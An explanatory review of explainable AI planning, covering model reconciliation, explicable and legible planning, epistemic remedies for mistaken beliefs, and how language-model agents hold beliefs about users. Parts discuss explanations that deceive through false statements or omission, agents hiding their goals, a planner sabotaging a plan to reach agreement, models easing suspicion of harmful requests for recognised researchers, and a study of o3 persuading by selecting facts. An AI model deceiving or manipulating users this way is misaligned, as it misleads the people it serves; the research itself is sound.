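| Rover | 10 | 9–10 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 1–2 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Deliveries | 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 4–5 | 9–14 |

The minimal explanations for blocks and the rover are much shorter than a full model patch, which lists every difference between the two models. Plan patches for the rover are barely shorter than the full patch. In the delivery problems, removing almost any fact from the agent's model made the plan look wrong, so the explanations are long and the backward search ends quickly.

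The search slows sharply as the number of differences between the models grows. In a separate test with blocks, the search for a minimally complete explanation of one problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Step 2 is the bottleneck because it requires solving a planning problem for every model.

Instead of this step, the approximate version checks that the plan works in the corrected model, that either its cost has fallen or the person's expected plan no longer works, and that every action contributes something the plan needs. In two delivery problems, it returned three corrections, while the shortest complete explanation had five. A person given only those three could still have thought of a better plan.

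Deleting facts at random simulates people who lack knowledge, but not people who hold false beliefs. The definitions cover both cases, but these tests don't measure how long explanations become when the person has to give up a belief.

### The same problem in logic

Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020), in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning*, write each model as a knowledge base, which is a set of logical formulas. The agent's knowledge base, KB_A, implies the statement that needs explaining, such as "this plan reaches the goal", while the person's, KB_H, does not. An explanation is a set ε of formulas from KB_A that makes the statement follow from KB_H too. If the new formulas conflict with old ones, the person also has to give up a set γ:

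updated KB_H = (KB_H ∪ ε) \ γ

The formulas describe the task one time step at a time. For example, G₁ means the goal holds at step 1, and A₀ means the agent takes action A at step 0. A plan is valid if at least one assignment of true and false to these variables satisfies all the formulas and has the agent carrying out the plan and the goal holding at the end. A valid plan is optimal, meaning as short as possible, if the goal is false at every earlier step in every assignment that satisfies the formulas.

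Logicians have theories of how to change a set of beliefs. Belief revision adds new information about an unchanged world while keeping as many of the agent's earlier beliefs as possible. Belief update handles information that the world has changed. Vasileiou and colleagues argue that neither is sufficient for explaining plans.

Their second example has two actions, which one can picture as opening a door with a key (A) or with a card (B). The agent has the key (P) but not the card (E), and its goal is an open door (G). Its plan is simply to use the key. The person does not know that the key opens the door, so their knowledge base contains:

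- the start and the goal: P₀, ¬E₀, ¬G₀, G₁;
- the conditions of the actions: A₀ → P₀ and B₀ → E₀;
- the card's effect: B₀ → G₁;
- the only way the door can come to be open: ¬G₀ ∧ G₁ → B₀;
- the rule that the agent takes one action at a time: ¬A₀ ∨ ¬B₀.

These formulas contradict one another. The door is closed at first and open afterwards, so the agent must have used the card, which it does not have. The person thinks the goal is out of reach, which need not mean they are confused. The contradiction arises because the encoding lists reaching the goal as a fact.

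The explanation adds that the key opens the door, A₀ → G₁, and that either action could have opened it, ¬G₀ ∧ G₁ → A₀ ∨ B₀. Adding these formulas is not enough, because the knowledge base still contains the old formula, under which only the card could have opened the door. Vasileiou and colleagues' method identifies that formula as wrong and replaces it with the agent's version. The knowledge base is then consistent, and the plan works in it.

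Vasileiou and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say that belief revision cannot be applied here because the person's knowledge base is inconsistent from the start. The standard rules for revision require a consistent result whenever the new information is consistent, as it is in this case. But they give no guidance on which old beliefs to keep, because revision stays as close as possible to the situations the old beliefs allow, and contradictory beliefs allow none. The agent's knowledge base fills this gap by providing a correct counterpart for each faulty formula.

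Belief update fails even in the simpler example, where the person's knowledge base is consistent and lacks only one action's effect. After the update, the person would still think the goal might have held from the start, or might never have been reached, because belief update allows for the world having changed.

Reconciliation also leaves some disagreements unresolved. If the agent believes that block A is on block B and the person believes the reverse, the explanation need not mention this difference unless it affects the plan.

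Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, turn this into a general search. It tries sets of formulas in increasing order of the number of formulas, the number that are new to the person, or the total length. To speed up the search, they first work out which facts must be true at each step if the agent carries out its plan. The method can then immediately replace any of the person's formulas that conflict with these facts, though it may correct mistakes that made no difference. They report that their approach is faster than the earlier search when explanations are long or knowledge bases are small.

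### Plans that are not the best

Many planners return any plan that works, and an explanation cannot prove that such a plan is the best. The 2022 framework therefore also covers explanations that show only that a plan works. If a user thinks the lift is broken, telling them that the lift works explains how A's plan can succeed.

The framework relies on this option for hybrid planning problems, which combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a generator that burns fuel as it runs. According to Vasileiou and colleagues, no general planner finds the best plans for such problems, and no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. In their example, a car must travel a set distance and stop. The plan with the fewest steps accelerates once and brakes once, but the car gets there sooner if it keeps accelerating until halfway. Their framework explains why a hybrid plan works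 but doesn't assess its quality.

Showing that a plan is valid doesn't necessarily explain why the agent chose it. A user who knows the lift works may still wonder why the assistant did not choose the stairs. A person may also think the agent's plan is impossible and expect a worse one. Chakraborti and colleagues note that even after this person learns that the agent's plan works, other mistakes in their model can make a third plan look better than either.

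The person may also be unable to find the best plan even with the right model, though the basic definition assumes that they plan as well as the agent. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest accepting an explanation if the plan's cost in the corrected model is within a set margin of the lowest cost, or comparing the plan with only a few of the best alternatives. Neither option helps the user who knows all the facts but has not compared 37 minutes with 14, because that user's model needs no correction.

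### When the agent is unsure what the person believes

Agents rarely know a person's model exactly. Sreedharan and colleagues let the agent mark the entries in Mᴴ that it is unsure about and assign each a probability. With k such entries, there are 2ᵏ possible models. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it works, and an explanation that works in all of them is called conformant.

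Suppose Fetch knows that the person has never heard of the arm rule or the tuck effect, but Fetch is only 80 per cent sure that they don't know the torso rule. Explaining the arm rule alone has a robustness of 0.8, because it fails if the person already knows the torso rule. Explaining both the arm rule and the tuck effect works whether or not the person knows the torso rule.

Checking every possible model would soon take too long, but checking two extreme ones is enough. Every uncertain entry makes the goal easier to reach in the most permissive model and harder to reach in the strictest. A plan that works in the strictest model works in all of them, and if the most permissive model contains no better plan, none of the others does either. The agent can therefore search for a conformant explanation much as before, testing these two models at each step.

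Conformant explanations often tell people things they already know. In one of Sreedharan and colleagues' examples, a robot scouting a disaster site is unsure about four items in its commander's model, which gives sixteen possible models. Its conformant explanation has three corrections, one of which tells the commander that clearing rubble requires a usable arm, which she already knew.

The robot can avoid this by asking questions and choosing its explanation based on the answers. Fetch could ask, "Do you think I need to lower my torso before I move?" If the person says no, explaining the arm rule is enough. If they say yes, explaining the tuck effect is enough, because they then see that tucking achieves what they thought required crouching. Either way, the person has to learn only one new fact.

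An ordinary search would often skip such questions, since an unhelpful answer can still leave the robot with a long explanation to give. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore let the search discount the costlier of the two outcomes by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

cost after the question = min(c₁, c₂) + γ max(c₁, c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of continuing after each answer. The lower γ is, the more readily the robot asks a question that might let it avoid a long explanation.

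The robot can give several listeners the same conformant explanation by treating their models as the possible models of one person. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot with two teammates who disagree about which corridors are passable and so expect different plans. The robot can explain its plan to both of them with the same three corrections. Giving a single explanation saves time, but each listener may hear corrections that only others need.

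All these methods assume that the agent has listed the right uncertainties. A person whose mistake is not on the list may still be puzzled even after a conformant explanation with a robustness of 1.

### Predicting the difference from the question

A person's question reveals something about their model. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" believes that there is a cup and that the robot should be able to grasp it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to identify from such questions where the user's model differs from that of a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. The robot does not need a full model of the user.

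The language model extracts the action and object from the question and compares them with the robot's records in four steps:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all? If not, it says so. For example, it has no entry for pineapples.
2. Is the action available now? If so, the robot replies that it can do it, and there was no real difference to explain.
3. Has the robot located the object in the current scene? If not, this is the explanation.
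4. Is the action on the list of blocked actions? If so, the robot names the missing condition, such as having to hold a bottle before pouring from it. If not, it replies that it has not learned the action.

The language model's contribution is to match everyday words with the robot's labels, so that "greenish cup" leads to an entry called green_mug.

The user can also correct the robot, which the basic framework does not allow. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot updates its record. If the robot has missed an object, a model that can interpret images searches the camera view for it and suggests how to move the wheelchair to see it better. If that fails, the user steers the arm to the object and the robot adds it to its records.

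Besch and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 40 episodes, running each three times. They judged the system correct in all of its explanations about objects the robot had not located, 78.8 per cent of its explanations of unmet conditions, and 78.1 per cent of its recovery suggestions. Many of the errors in explaining unmet conditions seemed to come from unusual labels, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes interpreted as a bag. When the researchers added a dictionary of such terms, accuracy on unmet conditions rose to 92.4 per cent.

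A version of the language model given only the camera image and some general context did considerably worse in every test. This is unsurprising, since a picture of a closed drawer does not show that the robot believes the drawer is open. The result confirms that the system was using the robot's records instead of guessing a plausible reason.

The accuracy figures average the ratings of one of the researchers and the language model that wrote the answers. The two raters agreed closely, but neither was independent of the system. The unmet conditions came from only 11 episodes, and no user study has yet tested whether the explanations help.

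The system avoids the problem of the unknown user model partly by answering a simpler question, which is why the robot cannot perform a single action. Model reconciliation usually explains why a whole plan is better than its alternatives. A user who asks "Why did you take the lift?" might not know about the ankle, might think the stairs are shorter, or might believe the lift is broken, and the system cannot tell which from the question alone. Besch and colleagues leave explaining why a plan is the best one to future work.

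The search also stops at the first difference it finds. A user who asks why the robot can't cut a pineapple will hear only that it doesn't recognise pineapples. If they try again with an apple, they will discover that it also hasn't learned to cut.

### False corrections and omissions

A false statement can make a plan look right just as easily as a true one. An assistant could persuade almost anyone to take the lift by saying that the stairs are closed. The search looks for the fewest corrections, so if false statements were allowed, it would sometimes return one in place of several true statements.

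Chakraborti and colleagues prevent this by requiring every correction to bring the person's model closer to the agent's. The agent may add only statements that appear in its own model, and remove only statements that do not appear there. The logic-based version has the same safeguard, because the explanation consists of formulas from the agent's own knowledge base.

Without this requirement, the planner could deceive the person with explanations it knows to be untrue, as both papers on the basic framework acknowledge. Both papers raise significant ethical concerns about this, but they also describe white lies, and the relationship between explanations, excuses and lies, as a neglected research topic. Neither paper specifies when such a lie would be acceptable.

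The requirement ensures that the agent is sincere, but not that it is right. If its model lists a broken lift as working, model reconciliation will pass the mistake on to a user who knew the lift was broken. The 2022 logical framework assumes that the agent's model is correct and complete, which rules out this case. Sreedharan and colleagues do not assume this, and leave the agent's mistakes to be corrected through further dialogue. Besch and colleagues' users can make such corrections by contradicting the robot.

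An explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out. A minimally complete explanation stops as soon as the plan looks best, even if the person still has other false beliefs. When a robot asks questions so that it can explain less, it takes advantage of what the person does not know. Sreedharan and colleagues note that one could see this as lying by omission, although people also choose which reasons to give when they explain things to each other.

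An agent can also avoid the need for corrections by choosing a plan the person already expects, at some cost to itself.

### Explaining what the designer wanted

Even a true and complete explanation can draw attention away from the person who shaped the agent's choices. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) describes a robot that has to reach a flag by the shortest route. The designer wants it to pass some advertisements, so they start the robot facing in that direction and place boxes that make a shorter, ad-free route too narrow. The robot can truthfully explain that it is wide and needs a wide passage, which accounts for its route but not for why the boxes are there.

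Caglar and colleagues therefore extend model reconciliation to explain the designer's influence as well. The full explanation has three parts:

- corrections after which the robot's plan is the best one in the person's model;
- any further corrections needed to show that every best plan also achieves the designer's goal;
- a change to the starting situation, within the designer's control, after which at least one best plan would not achieve that goal.

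In the example, the last part could be that without the boxes, the robot would have had a shortest route with no advertisements. This intervention is like those that test an agent's beliefs, except that it changes what the designer did and keeps the robot's goal the same.

All corrections must be true of the robot's model. If the environment really is the result of such a design, suitable corrections always exist for the first two parts, because the robot could disclose its entire model. The third part may be impossible, for instance if the starting situation satisfied the designer's goal before the designer did anything.

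The algorithm looks for the smallest total number of corrections and changes. In tests on five planning domains, it took between 8 and 76 seconds on average, while finding an ordinary minimally complete explanation took less than half a second. The designer's part usually added one item.

These tests measured speed, not the ability to uncover a hidden motive. Caglar and colleagues chose a random fact that the robot's plan brought about and treated it as the designer's goal. A designer with something to hide is unlikely to supply the explanation, so Caglar and colleagues expect the user to rely on an independent program. That program would have to infer the goal from the robot's behaviour and surroundings, and it could easily mistake a side effect for an intention. For example, a route chosen for safety may also pass some shops.

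## Plans that depend on what others are thought to believe

Model reconciliation keeps the plan and corrects the person's beliefs about the task. An agent can instead leave those beliefs alone and change its plan to suit them. Its choice then depends partly on what it thinks the person believes, so an explanation that cites only its own beliefs about lifts and doors will leave out one of its reasons.

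### Doing what the person expects

Researchers call this explicable planning. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2018), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, define it using the same two models as model reconciliation, the agent's own (Mᴿ) and the person's (Mᴴ). An explicable plan π reaches the goal in Mᴿ, though it need not be the cheapest plan there. In Mᴴ, it costs about as little as any plan can:

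C(π, Mᴴ) ≈ C*(Mᴴ)

Suppose a new footbridge with no steps gets people to the station in 12 minutes. Assistant A knows about it, but the user does not. The user knows about the sprained ankle and so expects the lift route, which takes 14 minutes. The lift route is then the explicable plan, although it takes two minutes longer.

Acting as an observer expects can take many more actions than necessary. In one of Chakraborti and colleagues' examples, an upgrade allows a Mars rover to carry all its samples at once. Once in position, the rover can take a photograph in a single action. An observer who doesn't know about the upgrade expects six actions, because they think the rover must first collect a soil sample and a rock sample and report on both.

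### Changing the plan or explaining it

Chakraborti and colleagues let the agent choose its plan and its explanation together, using a search called MEGA. As in model reconciliation, the explanation E must make the plan the best one in the person's model. Among the combinations that meet this condition, the agent looks for the one with the lowest score:

|E| + α × (C(π, Mᴿ) − C*(Mᴿ))

Here |E| is the number of corrections, and the bracketed term is the plan's extra cost compared with the agent's lowest-cost plan. The weight α determines how many corrections the agent would make to avoid one unit of extra cost.

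For A, the footbridge requires one correction and takes no extra time, so it scores 1. The lift requires no corrections but takes two extra minutes, so it scores 2α. A therefore chooses the lift if α is below 0.5.

With α at 0, the agent explains as little as possible, however inefficient the resulting plan is. It may still have to explain something, because the plan the person expects may not work. In a search-and-rescue demonstration, a commander outside a damaged building expects a robot to use a passage that is now blocked. The robot's most efficient route goes through gaps left by collapsed walls and requires three corrections to the commander's map. If the robot instead clears the rubble from another passage, it has to report only that the first passage is blocked.

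The maps that Chakraborti and colleagues used in an experiment show what the robot gives up by explaining less.

| Plan | Average corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's cheapest | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 |

MEGA searches through corrected versions of the person's model until it finds one whose best plan is also the agent's best plan. A single search covers every value of α, but it can be slow. In two standard planning domains, it took 1 to 45 seconds when the models differed in two places and 53 seconds to an hour and a half when they differed in ten.

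*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) points out that the search can also miss the best compromise, because it considers only one best plan for each corrected model. Another plan may be equally good in that model but better for the agent.

### Making explanations part of the plan

Sreedharan and colleagues treat each explanation as an action with its own cost, so a plan can include "tell the commander that the corridor is blocked" alongside "move to the next room". For every fact, the planner records whether it is true and whether the person believes it. The agent can take an action only if the action's conditions hold in the agent's model and the person believes they do. Explanations change what the person believes, and so make other actions available.

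An ordinary planner can solve the resulting problem. Sreedharan and colleagues add a check at the end of the search that the plan is also the best one in the person's corrected model.

They illustrate the method with another rescue robot, whose commander falsely believes that fire blocks a passage, that a door is locked and that a corridor near the goal is clear. The robot's most efficient route uses the passage, so it has to explain that the passage is clear and the corridor is blocked. If it goes through the door instead, it needs to explain only that the corridor is blocked, because the commander will see it open the door and realise that the door was unlocked.

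The costs in the example give these totals:

| | Passage | Door |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and opening doors | 80 | 100 |
| Explanations needed | 2 | 1 |
| Total if an explanation costs 1 | 82 | 101 |
| Total if an explanation costs 100 | 280 | 200 |

Opening the door becomes the better choice once an explanation costs more than 20. It moves the robot towards its goal and corrects the commander's belief, but the correction works only if the commander is watching and draws the right conclusion. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the planner rely on observers only to draw simple conclusions, not to reconstruct the robot's whole plan.

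In tests on five standard domains, the method solved 39 of 75 problems, compared with 22 for a simplified version of MEGA. The average run times are harder to interpret because several exceed the stated limit of 30 minutes per problem.

### Making the goal clear

Explicable planning matches what the observer expects the agent to do. Legible planning is meant to help an observer who does not know the agent's goal work it out. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) measures legibility as the probability that a person assigns the right goal to the agent after seeing part of its behaviour.

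Persiani and Hellström (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* that legible planning requires a second-order theory of mind. An observer who thinks a robot is heading for room 3 is using a first-order theory of mind. The robot cannot directly access that thought, so it has to estimate what the observer thinks its goal is. To plan legibly, the robot then aims to make the observer think its goal is room 3. The paper dates from October 2026, but its newest references are from 2020.

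The robot assumes that the observer expects efficient behaviour. For each possible goal g, it calculates how efficient its actions so far would be:

R(actions, g) = cost of the cheapest plan for g / cost of the cheapest plan for g that includes those actions

It then estimates how strongly the actions suggest each goal:

P(actions | g) ∝ exp(R(actions, g) / τ)

The smaller τ is, the more readily the observer rules out goals for which the actions would be inefficient.

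Suppose room 1 is four steps ahead and two to the left, and room 2 is four steps ahead and two to the right. The robot is heading for room 1. If it starts with two steps forward, it is still on a shortest route to both rooms, so the observer can't tell which one it is heading for. If it starts with two steps to the left, it is still on a shortest route to room 1, but a trip to room 2 would take ten steps in total instead of six. R is 1 for room 1 and 0.6 for room 2. With τ at 0.2, an observer who initially thought both rooms equally likely would be about 88 per cent sure of room 1.

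Turning early doesn't lengthen the route here, but the more legible route is often longer. Persiani and Hellström describe a scout robot searching a building while a commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The scout's most efficient route could suggest that it is heading for other rooms, so it takes a less efficient one that crosses obstacles but stays away from those rooms. It works out how the route will look on the commander's map, but uses its own map to calculate how efficient the route is.

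In tests on nine planning domains, the extra length of the most legible plans varied widely. In a kitchen domain, these plans scored 1.43 times as high for legibility as the shortest ones and were 26 per cent longer. In a block-stacking domain, they scored 2.44 times as high but were more than six times as long. Persiani and Hellström state that they could always gain legibility by accepting longer plans, but their results for an intrusion-detection domain show no gain when the observer saw every action. All the observers were simulated, so the tests don't show whether people would recognise the goals sooner.

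Agents that learn their behaviour face a similar trade-off. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, describe an agent trained to walk through tunnels on cells of a particular colour. They added a bonus to the value it gives actions that help an observer tell which colour it prefers. As they raised the weight of this bonus from 0 to 5, the agent's legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but the share of tunnels it completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99 to 87 per cent.

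Persiani and Hellström regard interpretable behaviour and explanation as two ways of bringing the observer's model of the agent closer to the agent's own. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) takes the same view. In the mirror model, the two models have the same structure and differ only in their probabilities, so they are easy to compare. However, this setup leaves out observers who think about the agent in different terms.

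An agent can use the same reasoning to hide its goal. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers both legible and illegible motion with several observers.

### Why the explanation must mention the other person's beliefs

Suppose A sends the user by the lift and the user asks why. The answer "Because of your ankle" explains why A chose the lift over the stairs, but not why A chose it over the footbridge, which has no steps either. A passed over the footbridge because it believed the user had not heard of it.

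We can confirm this by changing only A's belief about the user, so that A thinks the user already knows about the footbridge. The footbridge then requires no correction, so A chooses it for any α above 0. The original belief was therefore necessary for A's plan, and a faithful explanation has to include it: "I thought you hadn't heard of the footbridge, and saving two minutes didn't seem worth an explanation." The second half of that explanation comes from α, which is a value rather than a belief.

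Model reconciliation would not produce this explanation. The lift is already the best route in the user's model, so the method finds nothing to correct and returns an empty explanation. That explanation is complete by the method's own definition, but it omits the reason A gave up the faster route.

The user may never ask, either, because A chose the lift to avoid surprising them. The user then keeps taking the slower route. If A was wrong and the user did know about the footbridge, nobody corrects the mistake.

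A legible plan also needs an explanation that mentions the observer. If the commander asks why the scout crossed the obstacles, the faithful answer is that it wanted to make clear which room it was heading for, because it believed the commander might otherwise have had another room in mind. Had the scout thought the commander was already certain, the harder route would have had no advantage. The scout may well have been wrong to think the commander was uncertain, because in Persiani and Hellström's example it announces its goal at the start of the mission.

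### Reasoning about beliefs about beliefs

These explanations contain nested beliefs, such as "A believes that the user believes there is no footbridge". Sreedharan and colleagues allow only one level of nesting and assume that the robot knows exactly what the person believes. When several agents work together, one agent may also need to consider what a second believes about a third.

Epistemic planning covers such cases. Its actions can change beliefs as well as the world, and its goals can be about beliefs. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) describes actions that change the world, sensing actions that refine an agent's own beliefs, and announcements that influence others' beliefs.

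Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2022), in *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, use epistemic planning to resolve disagreements about whether a plan will work. They write "agent i believes φ" as

B_i φ

The formula B_i φ is true if φ holds in every situation that agent i considers possible. The operator can be nested, so B_Alice B_Bob φ means that Alice believes that Bob believes φ. Agents can have false beliefs, but they believe whatever follows from their beliefs, never believe both a statement and its negation, and are aware of what they do and do not believe.

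Whether a plan works depends on the starting situation. Shvo and colleagues write VAL(π, G) for the formula that is true exactly when plan π will achieve goal G. They derive the formula by working backwards from the goal, replacing what each action achieves with what it requires.

In their example, a rescuer called Bob is in the hall and wants a medical kit. He plans to go to room A and pick it up there. To pick it up, he and the kit must both be in room A. Moving there takes care of Bob's position, but requires him to start in the hall. The formula is therefore

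VAL(π, G) = at(Kit, RoomA) ∧ at(Bob, Hall)

Agents can have beliefs about this formula as they can about any other. If B_Bob VAL(π, G) is true, Bob believes that his plan will work.

Agent i perceives a discrepancy with agent j about a formula φ if

¬(B_i φ ∧ B_i B_j φ) ∧ ¬(B_i ¬φ ∧ B_i B_j ¬φ)

Agent i has a discrepancy with agent j over φ if i cannot say that they both believe φ or that they both believe it is false. This includes any case where i has no opinion on φ, even if j is equally unsure. The definition describes only i's view, and i may be wrong about what j believes.

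The definition compares what i believes a third agent, k, believes (B_i B_k φ) with what i believes j believes k believes (B_i B_j B_k φ).

### The medical kit

The other two agents in the example are Alice, who may be a robot or a virtual assistant, and Mary, who is human. Alice knows that the kit is in room B. She believes that Bob wrongly thinks it is in room A, and that Mary knows where it is but wrongly assumes that Bob does too. From Alice's point of view, the beliefs about Bob's two possible plans are as follows.

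| | Will going to room A work? | Will going to room B work? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's belief | no | yes |
| Bob's belief, according to Alice | yes | no |
| Bob's belief as Mary sees it, according to Alice | no | yes |

Alice can resolve the discrepancy about Bob's plan by telling him that the kit is not in room A. He will then agree with her that the plan won't work, but he will have nowhere to go, because he still believes that the kit is not in room B either. Alice also has to resolve the discrepancy about going to room B by telling him that the kit is there.

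If Alice is a robot, she can instead carry the kit from room B to room A. Bob's plan then works, and his belief is true even though he has learned nothing. An observer would need to know what Alice thought Bob believed to understand why she moved the kit.

Alice can also tell Mary that Bob believes the kit is in room A. Mary will then understand why Bob is heading for the wrong room and can predict what he will do next. This corrects Mary's belief about Bob but does not help Bob find the kit.

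A planning system could reach agreement with a user who doubts its plan by sabotaging the plan, since both would then believe that it won't work. Shvo and colleagues therefore allow extra conditions on the result, which can rule out agreement that defeats the purpose. A system explaining its own plan can require the user's belief to change to match its own. A robot meant to help without interrupting can require the opposite, as when Alice moves the kit. Further conditions can stop a remedy from spoiling other agents' plans.

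Goals can be about beliefs. In the technical appendix to *Resolving Misconceptions*, Bob has to deliver the kit and let Mary know that it has arrived. He knows where the kit is, but not that Mary's communication device is broken. Unless Alice warns him about the device, his plan would deliver the kit but fail to let Mary know. In another scenario, Bob wants to tell one person a secret without someone in the next room overhearing. Alice can tell him that the door between the rooms is open, or close it herself.

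### Finding a remedy automatically

Shvo and colleagues turn the search for a remedy into a planning problem in four steps:

1. Convert each belief, up to a chosen depth of nesting, into an ordinary true-or-false fact. "Alice believes that Bob believes the kit is in room A" becomes a single entry. An existing epistemic planner, RP-MEP, does this and gives each action the right effects on beliefs.
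2. Work backwards through the plan to find VAL(π, G).
3. Set the goal that Alice believes VAL(π, G) and believes that Bob does too, or that she believes it is false and believes that Bob does too.
4. Give the problem to an ordinary planner, which returns the shortest remedy.

The method cannot represent a belief that one thing or another is true, so step 3 has to split such statements into separate goals. Bob's plan fails if the kit is not in room A or if he is not in the hall. The planner can therefore succeed in any of three ways:

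- Alice and Bob both believe that the kit is in room A and Bob is in the hall;
- they both believe that the kit is not in room A;
- they both believe that Bob is not in the hall.

Moving the kit achieves the first of these goals, and telling Bob about room A achieves the second. In "both believe", Bob's belief means his belief as Alice represents it. Shvo and colleagues prove that any plan the algorithm returns resolves the discrepancy Alice perceives, but the proof does not show that the algorithm will find such a plan whenever one exists.

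The planner chose to communicate in 74 per cent of the test problems. This mostly reflects how the researchers set up the tests, since telling someone something usually took a single action. In the rescue domain, remedies that used communication averaged two actions, while those that changed the world averaged six. The results include only communication for discrepancies at greater depths, where carrying the kit to another room, for example, would not show Mary what Bob believes.

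### The cost of deeper nesting

Shvo and colleagues measured average run times at three depths of nested belief. At depth 2, Alice considers what Bob believes about the plan. At depth 3, she considers what Mary believes that Bob believes. At depth 5, the chain of beliefs runs from Alice through Mary, Charlie and Rose to Bob.

| Domain | Depth 2, seconds | Depth 3, seconds | Depth 5, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
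| Rescue | 1.93 | 2.31 | 1,552 |
| Driverlog | 1.51 | 3.77 | 473 |
| Depots | 20.9 | 37.4 | 4,028 |
| Logistics | 47.2 | 59.3 | out of memory |
| Zeno | 22.5 | 51.4 | out of memory |

The steep rise comes from the number of possible beliefs. Each statement consists of a basic fact, either true or false, preceded by "believes" or "does not believe" for any one agent at each level of nesting. Two agents and two levels give 32 statements, and five agents and five levels give 200,000, though some are redundant. The tests increased the number of agents along with the depth, so they do not show how much of the extra time comes from depth alone.

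This may matter little in practice, since the developers of RP-MEP, quoted by Shvo and colleagues, found that most interesting uses of nested beliefs need only two or three levels. The run times of some other epistemic planners do not depend on the depth of nesting, but nobody had yet tried them on this problem. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* tries to speed up epistemic planning in general by training neural networks to guide the search.

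### What the method leaves out

Beliefs in this method cannot contain "or", which excludes common kinds of uncertainty. If Bob thinks the kit is in either room A or room C, he will probably look in both, but Alice cannot represent that belief. Belle chose a more general logic partly for this reason, though he considers Shvo and colleagues' algorithm a good basis for implementing his own definitions. The method also lacks probabilities, so it could not represent the 0.9 probability that A assigned to the user being unable to manage stairs.

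Like Belle's account, the method addresses whether a plan works but not its cost, so it cannot explain why A and B choose different routes to the station. Shvo and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on what actions do, though they expect this assumption could be relaxed.

Alice also has to know Bob's goal and plan before the algorithm can start. She could infer them from his behaviour, but a few steps often fit several plans. If she guesses wrong, she may correct a belief that Bob was not relying on.

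Finally, the method assumes that agents are sincere and that others trust them. Alice can tell Bob something only if she believes it, and she expects him to believe whatever she tells him. In an experiment with 40 people, such messages corrected false beliefs about plans, but a listener with good reasons for disagreeing might be harder to persuade.

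## What language-model agents hold about their users, and what they say about it

Most of the agents described so far store their beliefs in a form that an analyst can look up and change, such as a table entry, a probability or a formula, but a language model does not. It is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In an agent built on a language model, some of the text the model generates triggers actions, such as searching a timetable.

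Suppose assistant A is an agent of this kind and recommends the lift. It has no stored *p* of 0.9 that an analyst could lower. Its information about the user can be in three places:

- the conversation, which includes the message about the ankle;
- stored memory, meaning notes that the agent's software saved from earlier conversations and copies into the text the model receives;
- activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes the text, which may encode something the user never wrote, such as that they are elderly.

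Researchers often refer to the information about a user in a language model's activations as the model's "beliefs" about that user. They mean inferences, right or wrong, that can affect the model's answers. A user can also ask the model why it made a recommendation, but the reply is more generated text and may not match what produced the recommendation.

### Removing a line and running the agent again

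Text is the easiest of these to change. The analyst deletes the message about the ankle, leaves the rest of the conversation alone and has the agent plan again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single pair of runs proves little. The analyst has to compare how often the agent chooses the lift over many runs:

effect of the message = P(lift, with the message) − P(lift, without it)

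If A chose the lift in 95 of 100 runs with the message and in 20 of 100 without it, the message would account for a difference of 75 percentage points.

The analyst has to delete the information everywhere it appears. If A replied "Sorry to hear about your ankle", that reply still contains the information after the user's message is gone. A saved note about the injury would also preserve it, so the analyst would have to remove the message and the note together, as with the message and the physiotherapy appointment. However, the software may copy only some of its notes into the text for each request, and a note that never reached the model cannot have influenced the plan.

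A model can be affected by text that nobody would think of as part of the request. Claude Code, a programming agent, for example, includes the user's e-mail address in the text the model receives. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, studied what happens when a model infers from such clues that it is talking to a well-known AI researcher or to someone at certain AI organisations. Models including Claude Sonnet 5 can then be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, reason more often and report lower confidence about their own behaviour. The effects vary between models and between the people they recognise. A user who wanted to know why the model helped with a request probably wouldn't think to ask about the e-mail address, so a contrastive question would not reveal this cause.

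### Withholding what the other person knows and wants

Information about a person is of little use to an agent that cannot plan with it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* by either giving a persuader information about another person or withholding it.

The persuader exchanges messages with a target about three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose, say, proposal A. The target does not know four of the effects and initially prefers C. Learning two particular facts would lead it to choose A, but learning everything would lead it to choose B. The persuader therefore must select facts according to what the target already knows and wants.

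In the "revealed" condition, the persuader saw the target's knowledge and preferences. In the "hidden" condition, it had to ask about them or infer them. The target in the first experiment was a program that always chose the best proposal given its preferences and what it had learned. It answered questions truthfully but gave no other information. The targets in the other two experiments were people, who used preferences the researchers assigned in the second experiment and their own preferences in the third. The persuader was either a person or o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

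| Target | o3, revealed | o3, hidden | People, revealed | People, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People with assigned preferences | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own preferences | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

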